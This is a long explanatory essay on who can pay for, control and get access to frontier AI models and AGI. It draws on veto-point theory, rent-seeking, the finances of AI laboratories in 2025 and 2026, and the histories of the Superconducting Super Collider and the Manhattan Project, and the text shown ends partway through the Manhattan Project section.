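# Governments, Companies and AGI: Who Can Pay for It, Who Can Control It, and Who Gets Access to Frontier Models

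## Who pays, who decides and who gets access

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Definitions vary, and there is no agreed test for whether a system qualifies. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) name OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as companies that explicitly aim to build roughly this kind of system. Their strongest systems so far are frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general capability reached at a given date. Private investors and large technology companies pay for most of the work. Governments buy the results, regulate some uses of them and occasionally consider building such systems themselves.

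People disagree about whether any government or company can realistically pay for AGI and keep control of it, and about who should have access to existing models. Developers have safety, secrecy and profit reasons to limit who can use their best models, and outsiders cannot easily tell which matters most.

### Funding, control and access

Someone who says the government should build AGI may want taxpayers to fund it, officials to control it, or every citizen to have access to it. Funding is the supply of money, chips and electricity. Control is the power to decide whether and with what safeguards a developer trains a model, and how anyone may use it afterwards. Access is the ability to use the model on the terms its holder sets.

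Different parties supported, controlled and could use GPT-NeoX-20B, a language model from February 2022. A sponsor supplied the computing power for training. EleutherAI, a research collective whose contributors mostly worked part-time, decided what to build and when to publish it. It then published the model's weights online, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. From that day, anyone with suitable hardware could run and modify the model, and neither the sponsor nor EleutherAI could have withdrawn it.

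A funder usually gets some control because it can threaten to stop paying. The threat works only if nobody else would replace the funding. As a customer, a government that buys a small share of a company's output has little power over the company, though it may have a great deal through the law.

Broad scenarios for the future of AI tend to specify who pays, who decides and who gets access all at once. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, describe a "US National Project" in which the American government races to build advanced AI and gain sole control over its development worldwide. They list limited spread of the technology among its advantages, so the scenario restricts access too. In their "Light-Touch" scenario, private companies carry on much as they do now, with little interference. Barnett and Scher consider both scenarios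 unacceptably dangerous and favour an internationally coordinated halt. Many arrangements lie between these two scenarios. A state can pay for a laboratory's computers without having the right to stop its work, and it can forbid the release of a model it did not fund.

### Why frontier models favour large budgets

Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. The developer, or the cloud company it rents from, must spend heavily on data centres and hardware (capital expenditure, or capex). Salaries, electricity and failed experiments add to the bill, and all this money is spent before the first customer pays anything. Even finding good training settings can cost too much for a small group. EleutherAI could not afford its own search at the scale it needed, so it based its settings on those that OpenAI had published for GPT-3, an earlier and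 larger model.

Answering one more question with a finished model costs little by comparison. Suppose, using invented numbers, that training costs $1 billion and each answer costs one cent. The average cost of an answer is the training cost divided by the number of answers, plus one cent. That is $1.01 at a billion answers and two cents at 100 billion. A rival that spent the same on training but sells only 10 billion answers has an average cost of eleven cents, more than five times as much, even if its model is just as good.

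So a company with many existing customers starts with an advantage, as does anyone who can survive an expensive failure and try again. But the advantage is limited, partly because answers also cost money to serve. In the example, serving 100 billion answers cost another $1 billion, as much as the training did, and a task that needs hours of automated work costs far more than a short reply. A rival may also reach the same capability later for less money, and the first developer would then lose the lead it paid for.

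### Veto points

Governments have large budgets too. They have more difficulty committing the money for long enough than finding it, because many people can stop public spending. Political scientists use the term "veto point" for a stage in a decision at which a person or body can stop or delay a project.

*Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results* (Immergut, 1990) develops the idea by comparing health reform in Sweden, France and Switzerland. In 1929 all three governments still only subsidised voluntary health insurance. Politicians in each country then proposed similar reforms, and elite private practitioners objected. By 1970 Switzerland had still not enacted national health insurance. France had introduced it, along with controls on doctors' fees. Sweden had done both and had also put every hospital doctor on a salary. The strength of the profession does not explain the difference,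 because Swedish doctors lost the most even though they were the scarcest of the three groups (one for every 1,120 inhabitants in 1959, against one for every 710 in Switzerland) and well over 90% of them belonged to a single association.

Immergut's explanation was the chain of decisions a bill must pass through. The Swedish cabinet could count on majorities in both chambers, so nobody further along the chain could overturn its decisions. French governments of the Fourth Republic had no stable majority, so doctors with allies in parliament could win concessions. Swiss opponents could force a referendum even after parliament had approved a law. On this account, a pressure group's influence depends on whether it can reach a point in the chain where a bill can be blocked.

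In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) defined a veto player as an individual or collective actor who must agree before the status quo can change. Change becomes less likely as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move apart, and as each one becomes more united internally. Internal unity matters because a proposer can look for votes within a divided chamber, but has nowhere to start if its members all think alike. Simply counting veto players can mislead, because two who want the same thing obstruct change no more than one does.

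A public AI project on an annual budget needs approval every year, and one refusal can end it, as when the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator under construction in Texas, in 1993. A company that spends its investors' money continues by default until someone stops it, and a government that wants to stop it through legislation must first get a bill past the veto players. The same legislature can therefore obstruct a state AGI project and protect a private one. Private projects also have veto points, including boards, lenders and planning authorities.

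The more approvals a project needs, the less likely it is to win them all. If a project needs five approvals and has an independent 90% chance of winning each, its chance of winning all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With ten approvals, the chance falls to 35%. The result is very sensitive to the chance of winning each approval. At 99% each, the project has a 95% chance of winning all five.

Approvals are often not independent, meaning that the outcome of one helps predict the others. Immergut argued that vetoes "do not appear randomly" and can be predicted from the party composition of each body, and one election can change several bodies at once. If all five approvals depend entirely on the same fact, the project has a 90% chance of getting them all. If no two bodies would ever object in the same circumstances, that chance drops to 50%. An early approval can also make later ones more likely.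 If the first raises the chance of each of the other four to 97%, the overall chance is about 80%. If a project can try once more after each refusal, again with a 90% chance, its chance is 99% at each stage and 95% overall.

Scholars of public administration have argued over this calculation for decades. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky used a model of this type in *Implementation*, and it made the success of any federal programme seem paradoxical. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, re-examined the model and concluded that its probabilities had no empirical basis and that it fitted only one special case of how programmes unfold. He added that success may even require organisations that depend on one another rather than independent ones. The 59% therefore illustrates how small risks accumulate, but it is not a forecast for a real project. A forecast would require knowing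 who holds the vetoes and what they want.

### Rent and rent-seeking

Economic rent is income beyond what it takes to keep a good or service in supply. David Henderson, in his encyclopedia entry at Econlib, an online economics library, gives the example of an employee who earns $150,000 but would stay in the job for $130,000. The other $20,000 is rent. Economists use the term "rent-seeking" for seeking privileges from government, such as a subsidy, a tariff or a rule that hampers competitors. They don't use it for an employee asking for a raise, though the words seem to fit. Henderson thinks "privilege seeking" would have been a better name.

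Tullock (1967), in *The Welfare Costs of Monopolies, Tariffs, and Theft*, began from studies that had estimated the cost of monopolies and tariffs to be very low. Econlib's biography *Gordon Tullock* cites one such estimate, by the economist Arnold Harberger, of around 0.1% of US gross national product in the 1950s. The usual method counted only the loss from sales that high prices prevent, and treated the extra money that the remaining buyers pay as a transfer rather than a loss. Tullock pointed out that firms use up real resources to win that transfer. A steel company that spends $1 million on a campaign for import restrictions may profit from it, even though the work of its lawyers and lobbyists produces no steel.

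Krueger coined the term "rent-seeking" in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), having reached the idea independently while studying import licences in developing countries. When officials granted licences in proportion to factory capacity, firms had reason to build plant that would stand idle. When officials divided licences among all applicants, too many small wholesalers entered the trade. When officials chose the recipients themselves, firms competed through trips to the capital, bribes or jobs for officials' relatives. Krueger estimated that rents from government controls equalled 7.3% of India's national income in 1964, and that rents from import licences alone equalled about 15% of Turkey's gross national product in 1968. These figures, which she called rough, measure the value of the rents, not how much firms wasted pursuing them. Tullock later suggested, tentatively,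 that spending on rent-seeking in democracies is not very large.

An AI company can earn money above its running costs in four ways, which people rarely distinguish in ordinary speech. The first is recovering a fixed cost. If the owner of the billion-dollar model described earlier charges three cents for an answer that costs one cent to run, the two-cent margin on the first 50 billion answers only pays back the training. Nobody would have trained the model without the prospect of that margin, so it contains no rent in the economist's sense, however large it looks next to the cost of a single answer.

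Once the company has recovered its investment, it may still be months ahead of its rivals and earn a temporary profit, which shrinks as they enter the market and cut prices. Investors who expect most of their bets to fail may need the prospect of some such profit before they invest, though how much is hard to say. If rivals cannot enter, because they cannot raise the money or they lack an input that one firm holds, the profit lasts and becomes monopoly profit. None of these profits requires a favour from the state. Rent-seeking in the strict sense means spending money or effort to obtain such a favour, for example a licensing rule that only established firms can satisfy.

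People who call AI companies rent-seekers usually mean that the companies earn monopoly profits, or that a leader profits by keeping a powerful model to itself and charging for its use. Persistently high margins and rivals who fail to catch up would support that complaint. Showing rent-seeking in Tullock's and Krueger's sense would instead require evidence of what a company asked of government and what it got. Safety rules are hard to judge because a costly testing requirement can both protect the public and keep out small competitors, and a company that lobbies for it may sincerely want the protection. It helps to ask whether a newcomer that met the same safety standard would be free to compete.

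### From secrecy to open weights

A developer with a finished model has a range of options, from keeping it private to publishing it.

| Option | What outsiders can do | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Full secrecy | Nothing; they may not know that the model exists | Outsiders hold nothing |
| Internal deployment: the developer's own staff use the model | Nothing directly, though they may buy products that staff built with it | All use, at any time |
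| Selected testers | Chosen people or organisations run agreed tasks, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public would get | Future use, but not what testers have learned |
| Paid API: use over the internet on the developer's servers | Accepted customers send requests, receive answers and build products on them | Future use, customer by customer, but not answers already sent |
| Open weights | Anyone can download the model, run it privately, retrain it and remove its safeguards | Nothing, once others hold copies |

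Selected testing and the paid API are both forms of structured access, in which the developer keeps the weights and decides who can use the model and for what. OpenAI released GPT-3 through a paid API in 2020, which gave other companies a pattern to follow. An API lets a developer watch for misuse, raise prices or replace the model overnight. Customers therefore risk building a business on a service that later changes or disappears. Researchers who want to examine a model's internal workings generally need the weights, which an API does not provide.

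A customer with only API access can still collect a model's answers and train another model on them, a technique known as distillation, and so permanently acquire some of its abilities. Developers also decide separately how much to publish about their methods. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private but published training settings that EleutherAI then used. The chip-maker NVIDIA released the code for its Megatron language model without the weights, which suited its business because the code helps people train their own models on NVIDIA's hardware. All these routes contribute to diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developer to others.

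The choice of how to release a model affects control as much as access. While a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can shut it down, and a government with legal power over the developer can order it to do so. Once the weights are openly released, neither can shut the model down. A cautious developer can start with a few testers and widen access later, but it cannot narrow access again after releasing the weights.

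### Four questions for each case

These distinctions lead to four questions that one can put to a particle accelerator as well as to a language model.

An account of who paid should include chips, land and electricity as well as money, and should separate promised sums from those spent.

The people or bodies that could have stopped the project are those whose refusal would have ended or delayed it, even if they never refused.

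Who got access? It matters which form of access they got, on what conditions, and whether anyone could later withdraw it.

Profit is the easiest gain from a frontier model to count, but knowledge, military advantage and early use of the model inside the company that built it can be worth as much. These other gains may go to people who paid nothing toward the model.

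## The 2020 forecast that large companies would pay for scaling

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. Two months later, *Are we in an AI overhang?* (Jones, 2020) predicted that large technology companies would soon pay for models a hundred times bigger. Andy Jones, who had just started working on AI safety, was worried about an "overhang", a period when people could build a transformative AI system but don't because nobody has realised it is possible. When somebody tries, the system is far more capable than anyone expected.

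### Jones's argument

The computing power for GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million, and Jones guessed from the length of the author list and the size of OpenAI that labour had cost another $10 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital expenditure. Together that came to $120 billion a year, which he rounded to $100 billion. At GPT-3's prices, a hundred times the computing power would cost $500 million, so a budget of $1 billion, about 1% of the three companies' combined spending, would cover the whole project. Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology that Jones thought was much further from the market.

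The price could also fall. The $5 million estimate assumed expensive chips running well below their top speed. Jones calculated that the cheapest suitable hardware could in principle do the same work for about a fortieth of the cost. He doubted that anyone could achieve that saving in practice, since someone would otherwise have built GPT-3 much sooner.

Jones thought the companies had everything they needed to scale up language models except the will. Their executives only had to stop seeing the models as a research curiosity and start asking when they would be profitable. Jones expected GPT-3 to change their minds and trigger the larger projects at "Google, Facebook and the like, with timelines measured in months".

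Jones then considered what might prevent this. OpenAI's measurements suggested that the gains from enlarging such models might break down at roughly three times GPT-3's computing power, but he suspected this limit came from the short passages of text in OpenAI's tests. He was less worried about data, because the world's 130 million books alone contain more than the 10 trillion words or word-pieces that a model 1,000 times larger would need. The supply of chips was a more serious obstacle. GPT-3 had needed about 1% of the data-centre hardware that NVIDIA sold in a quarter, so one project a hundred times larger would take a full quarter's sales, and several at once could exhaust the supply. NVIDIA could make more chips, but probably not within months.

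Commoditisation is the constraint that matters most for who pays. If many companies train similar models, competition drives the profit on each towards zero, and a company that foresees this has little reason to spend $1 billion. A drug company can recover its research costs because a patent keeps competitors out for years, but Jones pointed out that trained models have no such protection.

The invented model from the previous section costs $1 billion to train and one cent per answer to run, and each answer sells for three cents. A single company selling 100 billion answers earns $2 billion above its running costs, twice what it spent on training. If five companies each train an equally good model and split the same market equally, each earns only $400 million above its running costs and loses $600 million after paying for training. Once they compete on price, the margin shrinks towards zero.

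Jones doubted that this would hold companies back in the near term, because the models could take over so much human work. But he expected it to become the main limit after a further thousandfold increase, unless AI companies grew to an unprecedented size or governments took over the funding.

### Money without conviction

One reader asked in the comments why Google, which had capable researchers and had invented the transformer, the design on which GPT-3 is based, had not already trained such a model. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, replied that Google's two AI laboratories did not believe in the scaling hypothesis, the idea that simple neural networks become generally intelligent if developers make them large enough and train them on enough varied data. Gwern described Google Brain as too practical and too focused on the short term for such an expensive speculation. DeepMind, in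 Gwern's account, thought that AGI required inventing the equivalents of the brain's parts one by one, and it had no need to gamble because it had Google's money. OpenAI had less money and fewer people and could not win by DeepMind's method, so it had the most to gain from betting on an idea that its competitors rejected.

OpenAI's competitors could have copied GPT-3 at a cost that was trivial next to their other projects, but Gwern wrote that they lacked "the courage of their convictions". His 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* described GPT-3 as expensive by the standards of machine learning but cheap by those of commercial, military or government budgets. He estimated that even models with trillions of parameters, more than ten times the size of GPT-3, would cost perhaps $10 million to $100 million. He nevertheless thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research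 philosophy, "much less kick off an 'arms race'".

Jones and Gwern agreed that the money was available but disagreed about whether its owners would spend it. Others in the discussion doubted that holding back was a mistake. One suggested that Google might be right for the next five years, because a more accurate model might not be worth the extra computing power. Another replied that even someone who gave this view a 30% chance of being right should spend the billion dollars, given a 70% chance of being first with a technology worth a trillion. At those odds, the bet has a positive expected return if the prize exceeds about $1.4 billion. But the prize is only what one company can keep, and commoditisation could make that a small part of what the technology is worth to everybody.

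Nine months after publishing the post, Jones called it "pretty 'shrill'" and wrote that reality had "substantially undershot my fears". He still saw a substantial chance that somebody would reveal a model ten times larger than GPT-3 within 18 months, his upper limit for "months". He considered a hundredfold increase very unlikely in that time. He had assumed that other people were about as impressed by GPT-3 as he was, but he was an outlier. The budgets were as large as he had said, but persuading the people who controlled them was "apparently much harder than I thought". He added that he was not unhappy about this.

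### How the forecast turned out

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates how many arithmetic operations developers used to train their models. The figures for the two later models are approximate because their developers did not publish totals.

| Model | Developer | Release | Operations in training (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 |
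| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | about 64 |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | about 1,500 |

GPT-4 was six doublings larger than GPT-3 and came 34 months later. At that pace, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years, about twice Jones's upper limit of 18 months. His timing was off, though not by much for a forecast of this kind. By 2025 a developer had passed the thousandfold increase that he had treated as close to speculation.

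He was right about where most of the money would come from but wrong about how it would be spent. He had imagined Google and Facebook running the larger projects themselves. Both do train large models, but OpenAI built GPT-4 with Microsoft's backing, and Elon Musk's start-up xAI built Grok-3.

The delay fits Gwern's explanation but doesn't prove it. A company might decline to train a huge model because it doubts that scaling works, because it believes in scaling but expects competitors to take the profit, or because it can't buy enough chips. Gwern was also too pessimistic about the rivals. Two years later, he said that DeepMind and Google Brain had both "moved enormously towards scaling". By then he thought that management held them back more than doubts about scaling did, and that their researchers were leaving for start-ups where they could release products.

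### How the money reaches the laboratories

Corporate spending has since grown far beyond the budgets that Jones considered large. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up the companies' own guidance and found that, as of October, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expected $720–740 billion of capital expenditure in 2026. The total had risen from about $640 billion in January to a peak of up to $745 billion in July, then slipped, mainly because suppliers were late in delivering capacity to Microsoft. Jones's three companies account for about $590 billion of the October total, roughly ten times the capital spending he attributed to them in 2020. At that rate they would spend $1 billion in less than a day. Much of this pays for ordinary cloud services and for running finished models, so the total overstates spending on AGI research.

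A start-up may receive part of the money from a cloud company, which buys shares in it or makes it a loan that the cloud company can later convert into shares. In exchange, the start-up signs a long contract to rent the cloud company's computers, so some of the investment returns to the cloud company as sales.

Anthropic's arrangements are the best documented because it published its prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $15 billion more, and Google had invested about $23 billion and promised another $20 billion, according to Bloomberg calculations from the filing reported in Hindustan Times's *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that Amazon had invested at least $13 billion and promised up to $20 billion more. Both accounts total $33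 billion, so they may differ only over how much Amazon has already paid. Anthropic, in turn, must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and $114.5 billion with Google by 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. It owes Microsoft a further $44.9 billion on similar terms.

Critics call these deals circular because the same companies put money in and take it back out. Such a deal can make demand look stronger than it is if the laboratory has no other source of money. Anthropic also earns money from customers, who paid it $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. But 48% of its revenue came through the cloud companies' marketplaces, where Amazon, Google or Microsoft bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Anthropic's fees to such partners rose by $2.7 billion in a year. The cloud companies earn rent on the computers and a commission on the sales, and their shares also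 gain value if the laboratory succeeds.

Lenders also help pay for scaling. In one type of deal that Hindustan Times describes, a company set up only for this purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic. Broadcom, a chip-maker, promises to back the debt. The first such deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion on the day Anthropic published its prospectus. The debt does not count as Anthropic's own borrowing, but the rent Anthropic pays is used to repay the lenders.

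### What the laboratories earn and owe

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold shares worth $81.3 billion in the largest public offering to date, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*, and ended the day worth about $1.75 trillion. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June but has not published a prospectus, so most figures about it come from journalists' sources.

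| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $4.6 billion | $13 billion (Financial Times report) |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17 billion | About $10 billion (press reports of an investor presentation) |
| Operating loss in the same quarter | $567 million | $10.9 billion (unnamed source) |
| Computing commitments | More than $500 billion over about a decade | About $750 billion by the end of the decade (press report) |
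| Cash and short-term investments | $131.7 billion in June, plus about $79.4 billion from the listing | More than $130 billion in September (company statement) |

US rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus, but companies may leave figures for part of a year unaudited. The quarterly figures for both companies are therefore less reliable than Anthropic's figure for 2025.

A company's net loss can be much larger than its loss from operations. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion came from a rise in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. As Anthropic's valuation rises, the notes become worth more to the investors who hold them, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss to Anthropic even though no cash leaves the company. Its operating loss over the same six months was $693 million, and in the second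 quarter it made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion.

OpenAI's losses are more ordinary. It spent $34 billion in 2025, nearly three dollars for each dollar it earned, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). In December 2026, The Information reported, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI would burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, while revenue tripled to $105 billion (CNA, *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026*, 2026).

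Annualised revenue, which start-ups like to quote, needs particular care. OpenAI calculates it by adding up active subscriptions and projecting recent usage over a whole year. At the start of October, *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearing $70 billion. Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, later said that it had been close to $50 billion at the end of September. Quarterly revenue of $10 billion corresponds to $40 billion a year, which fits Friar's figure much better, given that OpenAI's sales were growing.

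### Could private funding fail?

A laboratory must order computing power years before it knows how many customers it will have. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a podcast in early 2026 that if revenue grows fivefold in a year instead of tenfold, "then you go bankrupt". Anthropic's commitments of more than $500 billion come to about $50 billion a year if spread evenly over a decade. Its latest quarterly revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year, which would cover those commitments but leave little for anything else. Its revenue growth slowed from about 140% in the second quarter to about 45% in the third, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) notes that five customers supply a quarter of the revenue.

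OpenAI has a much wider gap between its commitments and its revenue. Its commitments of $750 billion, spread over the four years to the end of 2030, would average almost $190 billion a year. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months before and nearly 20% below its internal target. These figures come from unnamed people in a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times carried as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Suppliers might accept smaller or later payments rather than see such a large customer fail, but they would have to explain the shortfall to their own lenders.

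The cloud companies once paid for data centres out of their profits. By autumn 2026 Google, Meta and Amazon were spending more cash than they took in, while Microsoft still had cash left over, according to Business Standard's editorial *AI capex boom* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent, planned to sell $85 billion of new shares, and Meta planned to sell $95 billion. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reported that five technology companies had issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months. It also reported Bank of America's estimate that capital spending could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027 and leave the companies spending it about $163 billion short.

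Investors have begun to object. The four companies lost $900 billion of market value in one day after publishing their third-quarter results. Some current and prospective investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week of hearing details of its finances, according to a Reuters report in Arizona Daily Star, *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). According to figures that EconoTimes labels unverified in *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026), OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but by December it was seeking up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion.

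Yet the same investors bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic's shares a few weeks after the sell-off, while the wider market was falling. Google's cloud revenue also doubled in a year, which shows real demand for computing. A general collapse of private funding therefore looks less likely than a shake-out, in which a laboratory with large commitments and slow sales cannot raise its next round. Companies with profits from other businesses would be best placed to take over its data centres and chips. The laboratory could also turn to the state for guarantees. Either outcome would reduce the number of independent developers, but development would continue.

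### Who controls a laboratory funded this way

Microsoft had backed OpenAI since 2019 and licensed GPT-3 in 2020, but it had no vote when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. It offered to hire him and any employees who wanted to follow. Most of the staff threatened to go, and Altman was back within five days. Microsoft had influence because it could rebuild the laboratory with its own computers and OpenAI's staff.

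OpenAI restructured in October 2025, leaving Microsoft with a 27% stake in its commercial arm, worth $135 billion according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Files for IPO Just Days After Anthropic* (2026). The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the board. The two companies announced that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services and that Microsoft would give up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing contracts. They also agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have built AGI, because Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue was due to end at that point. Each company therefore stood to gain from a different interpretation of the contract's definition of AGI.

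Market commentators in ITWeb's *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* (2026) put Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at a fifth. If that share applied to all sales, OpenAI would have owed Microsoft about $2 billion for the third quarter of 2026, even though OpenAI lost $10.9 billion that quarter. Unlike a shareholder, who has to wait for profits, a partner with a share of revenue gains from every sale, so Microsoft has a reason to want OpenAI's models on the market quickly, whether or not they are profitable.

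Anthropic's founders have kept more formal control. Their single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on important matters, so Amazon and Google cannot outvote them, and an independent trust elects most of the board. But Amazon and Google can see Anthropic's prices and contract terms while selling rival models to the same customers, and Anthropic warned investors that they might favour their own models. Having three large suppliers limits what any one of them can demand. Suppliers are also constrained because a cloud company that cut off a laboratory would lose a major customer and damage its own investment.

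A laboratory's computing commitments may constrain it more than any shareholder does. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make new systems safe and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But Anthropic's computing contracts cost about $1 billion a week on average over their term, and much of that is due even if the computers go unused. The company could delay a new model and use the computers to serve customers with existing ones, which would cover some of the cost for as long as those models remained competitive. A long delay while rivals continued would be much harder to afford.

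## The Superconducting Super Collider, Apollo and the Manhattan Project

The US government has paid for several scientific projects that no company would have taken on. It built the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project and put people on the Moon in the Apollo programme, but it abandoned the Superconducting Super Collider after spending about $2 billion. People who doubt that a government could build AGI can cite the collider, while those who want a state-run project tend to cite the bomb. All three projects needed money from Congress year after year, so we can use them to test the claim that large public projects fail at veto points, the stages at which somebody can stop them.

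### The Super Collider's site and price

The Superconducting Super Collider was to be a ring of magnets 87 kilometres around that would smash protons together at 40 trillion electron volts (TeV), more than 20 times the energy of the most powerful American accelerator. Physicists called for it in 1983, and President Reagan approved it in January 1987. *A bridge too far* (Riordan, 2016) describes the project as a deliberate attempt to win back American leadership in a field where Europe was pulling ahead.

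Many physicists wanted to build the collider at or near Fermilab, a laboratory outside Chicago that already had accelerators and people who knew how to run them. Riordan and his co-authors later estimated that building at a new site in Texas added about $2 billion to the cost. But the project promised more than 2,000 skilled jobs, and the Department of Energy could not award it to a state without a competition. It invited bids from every state and in November 1988 chose Waxahachie, a town south of Dallas.

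The choice of Texas gave members of Congress from the losing states less reason to support the collider, which is a common explanation for what followed. But their support doesn't seem to have disappeared suddenly. In 1989, with the site already settled, the House of Representatives voted 331 to 92 to go ahead with construction. The choice probably hurt the project later, when it was in trouble and few states had jobs to defend.

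On a like-for-like basis, the collider's estimated price had nearly doubled by 1993. Critics said that year that it had risen from $4.4 billion to more than $11 billion in five years (Los Angeles Times, 1993). That comparison probably exaggerates the growth, because the early estimate was roughly $6 billion once it allowed for inflation, according to the physicist Weinberg (1995). In 1989 a senior department official promised to build the collider for $5.9 billion or not at all. Later that year, designers found that they needed roughly $2 billion more to be confident of reaching the intended rate of collisions. By 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, was telling Congress to expect a price under $11 billion, with no firm figure until the following June, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Looking Back* (1993).

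Wolfgang Panofsky, the founding director of a Californian accelerator laboratory, suggested reducing the collider's energy from 40 TeV to 35, which would have saved hundreds of millions of dollars. An advisory panel unanimously kept it at 40. Its scientific reason was that a weaker machine might miss the particles physicists were looking for. Riordan sees a political reason as well. CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, was planning a 14 TeV collider, and the closer the American design came to that energy, the harder it would be to explain why the United States didn't simply join the Europeans.

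### How Congress cancelled it

| House vote | For the collider | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 331 | 92 | 78% |
| June 1992 | 181 | 232 | 44% |
| 24 June 1993 | 150 | 280 | 35% |
| 19 October 1993 | 143 | 282 | 34% |

The size of the collider's 1992 defeat in the House stunned both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Drop Costly Super Collider* (1992). The Senate restored the money that year. The American Institute of Physics' *House Roll Call Vote on Cancellation of Superconducting Super Collider* (1993) records that the House tried again in June 1993. An amendment by Jim Slattery, a Kansas Democrat, cut $400 million and left the rest to pay for closing the site. The Senate again wanted to continue the project.

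Both chambers must pass the same spending bill, so negotiators from each met to agree on a text. Supporters of the collider kept its critics out of the talks and came back with the full $640 million. Many House members resented being overruled by a few colleagues on the appropriations committees, which write the spending bills, and the House sent the bill back with instructions to cancel the project. Senator J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana, the collider's leading supporter in Congress, conceded. The Senate then passed the revised bill by 89 votes to 11, and the $640 million went to closing out contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Measure to Kill Super Collider Goes to Clinton*. The vote is poor evidence of what senators thought of the collider, because the same bill paid for energy and water projects nationwide.

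The project's funding ran out unless both chambers renewed it, so the House could end the project alone. The Senate could only hope that the House would back down, as it had in 1992. The veto-point account explains well how the House could do this, but not why it did so four years after approving construction by a large majority. The procedure had not changed, so the explanation must lie in what members wanted.

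The federal deficit partly explains why Congress cancelled the collider. Slattery told the House that members would have less reason to worry about such spending without a $300 billion deficit, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Selections from House Debate on Superconducting Super Collider Funding* (1993). The disputed $640 million was only about 0.2% of that deficit, so cancelling the project was mostly a signal that Congress was serious about reducing it. New members were keen to send that signal, and 81 of the 113 who voted opposed the collider. But longer-serving members also opposed it by a wide margin, and 85 of its last 143 supporters were Democrats, so neither the newcomers nor one party was solely responsible for the outcome.

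The international space station had many of the same problems but survived. It supported far more jobs, in many more districts. A spokesman for the collider's laboratory complained that his project was big enough to be noticed but provided too few jobs to outweigh the case for cancelling it. Even so, the House kept the station by only one vote, 216 to 215, the day before it voted 280 to 150 against the collider.

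Foreign governments declined to contribute much to the collider. Reagan had presented it as a way to beat other countries at physics, which gave them little reason to help pay for it. In early 1993 O'Leary circulated a draft letter in which President Clinton would ask Japan for $1 billion. Riordan found memos in which Clinton's advisers opposed sending it. The National Security Council feared that Japan would think the collider mattered more to Washington than Japanese aid to Russia. Clinton never sent the letter. Riordan thinks the money might have saved the project, though by then the House had already voted once to kill it.

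CERN's collider also went over budget, with its cost rising from an estimated 2.8 billion Swiss francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009. It needed the consent of more governments than the American project did, but CERN's council obtained firm commitments from more than 20 nations before approving construction. The council dealt with later overruns privately and usually by consensus, and no national parliament voted each year on whether to abandon the machine. Funding may be more secure when several governments commit to it once than when a single legislature can reconsider it every year.

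CERN also made the discovery that American physicists had hoped to make in Texas. Its collider found the Higgs boson while running at about half its designed energy. American taxpayers had paid for miles of tunnel that was left empty, and Texans had paid an additional share through their state.

### How the Manhattan Project avoided Congress

Vannevar Bush, who directed American scientific research during the Second World War, told President Roosevelt at the end of 1942 that an atomic bomb would cost $400 million. He warned that justifying the expense to an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" of the work. Wellerstein's *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (2011) adds that Bush also doubted whether any such committee could be persuaded that the bomb was more than science fiction.

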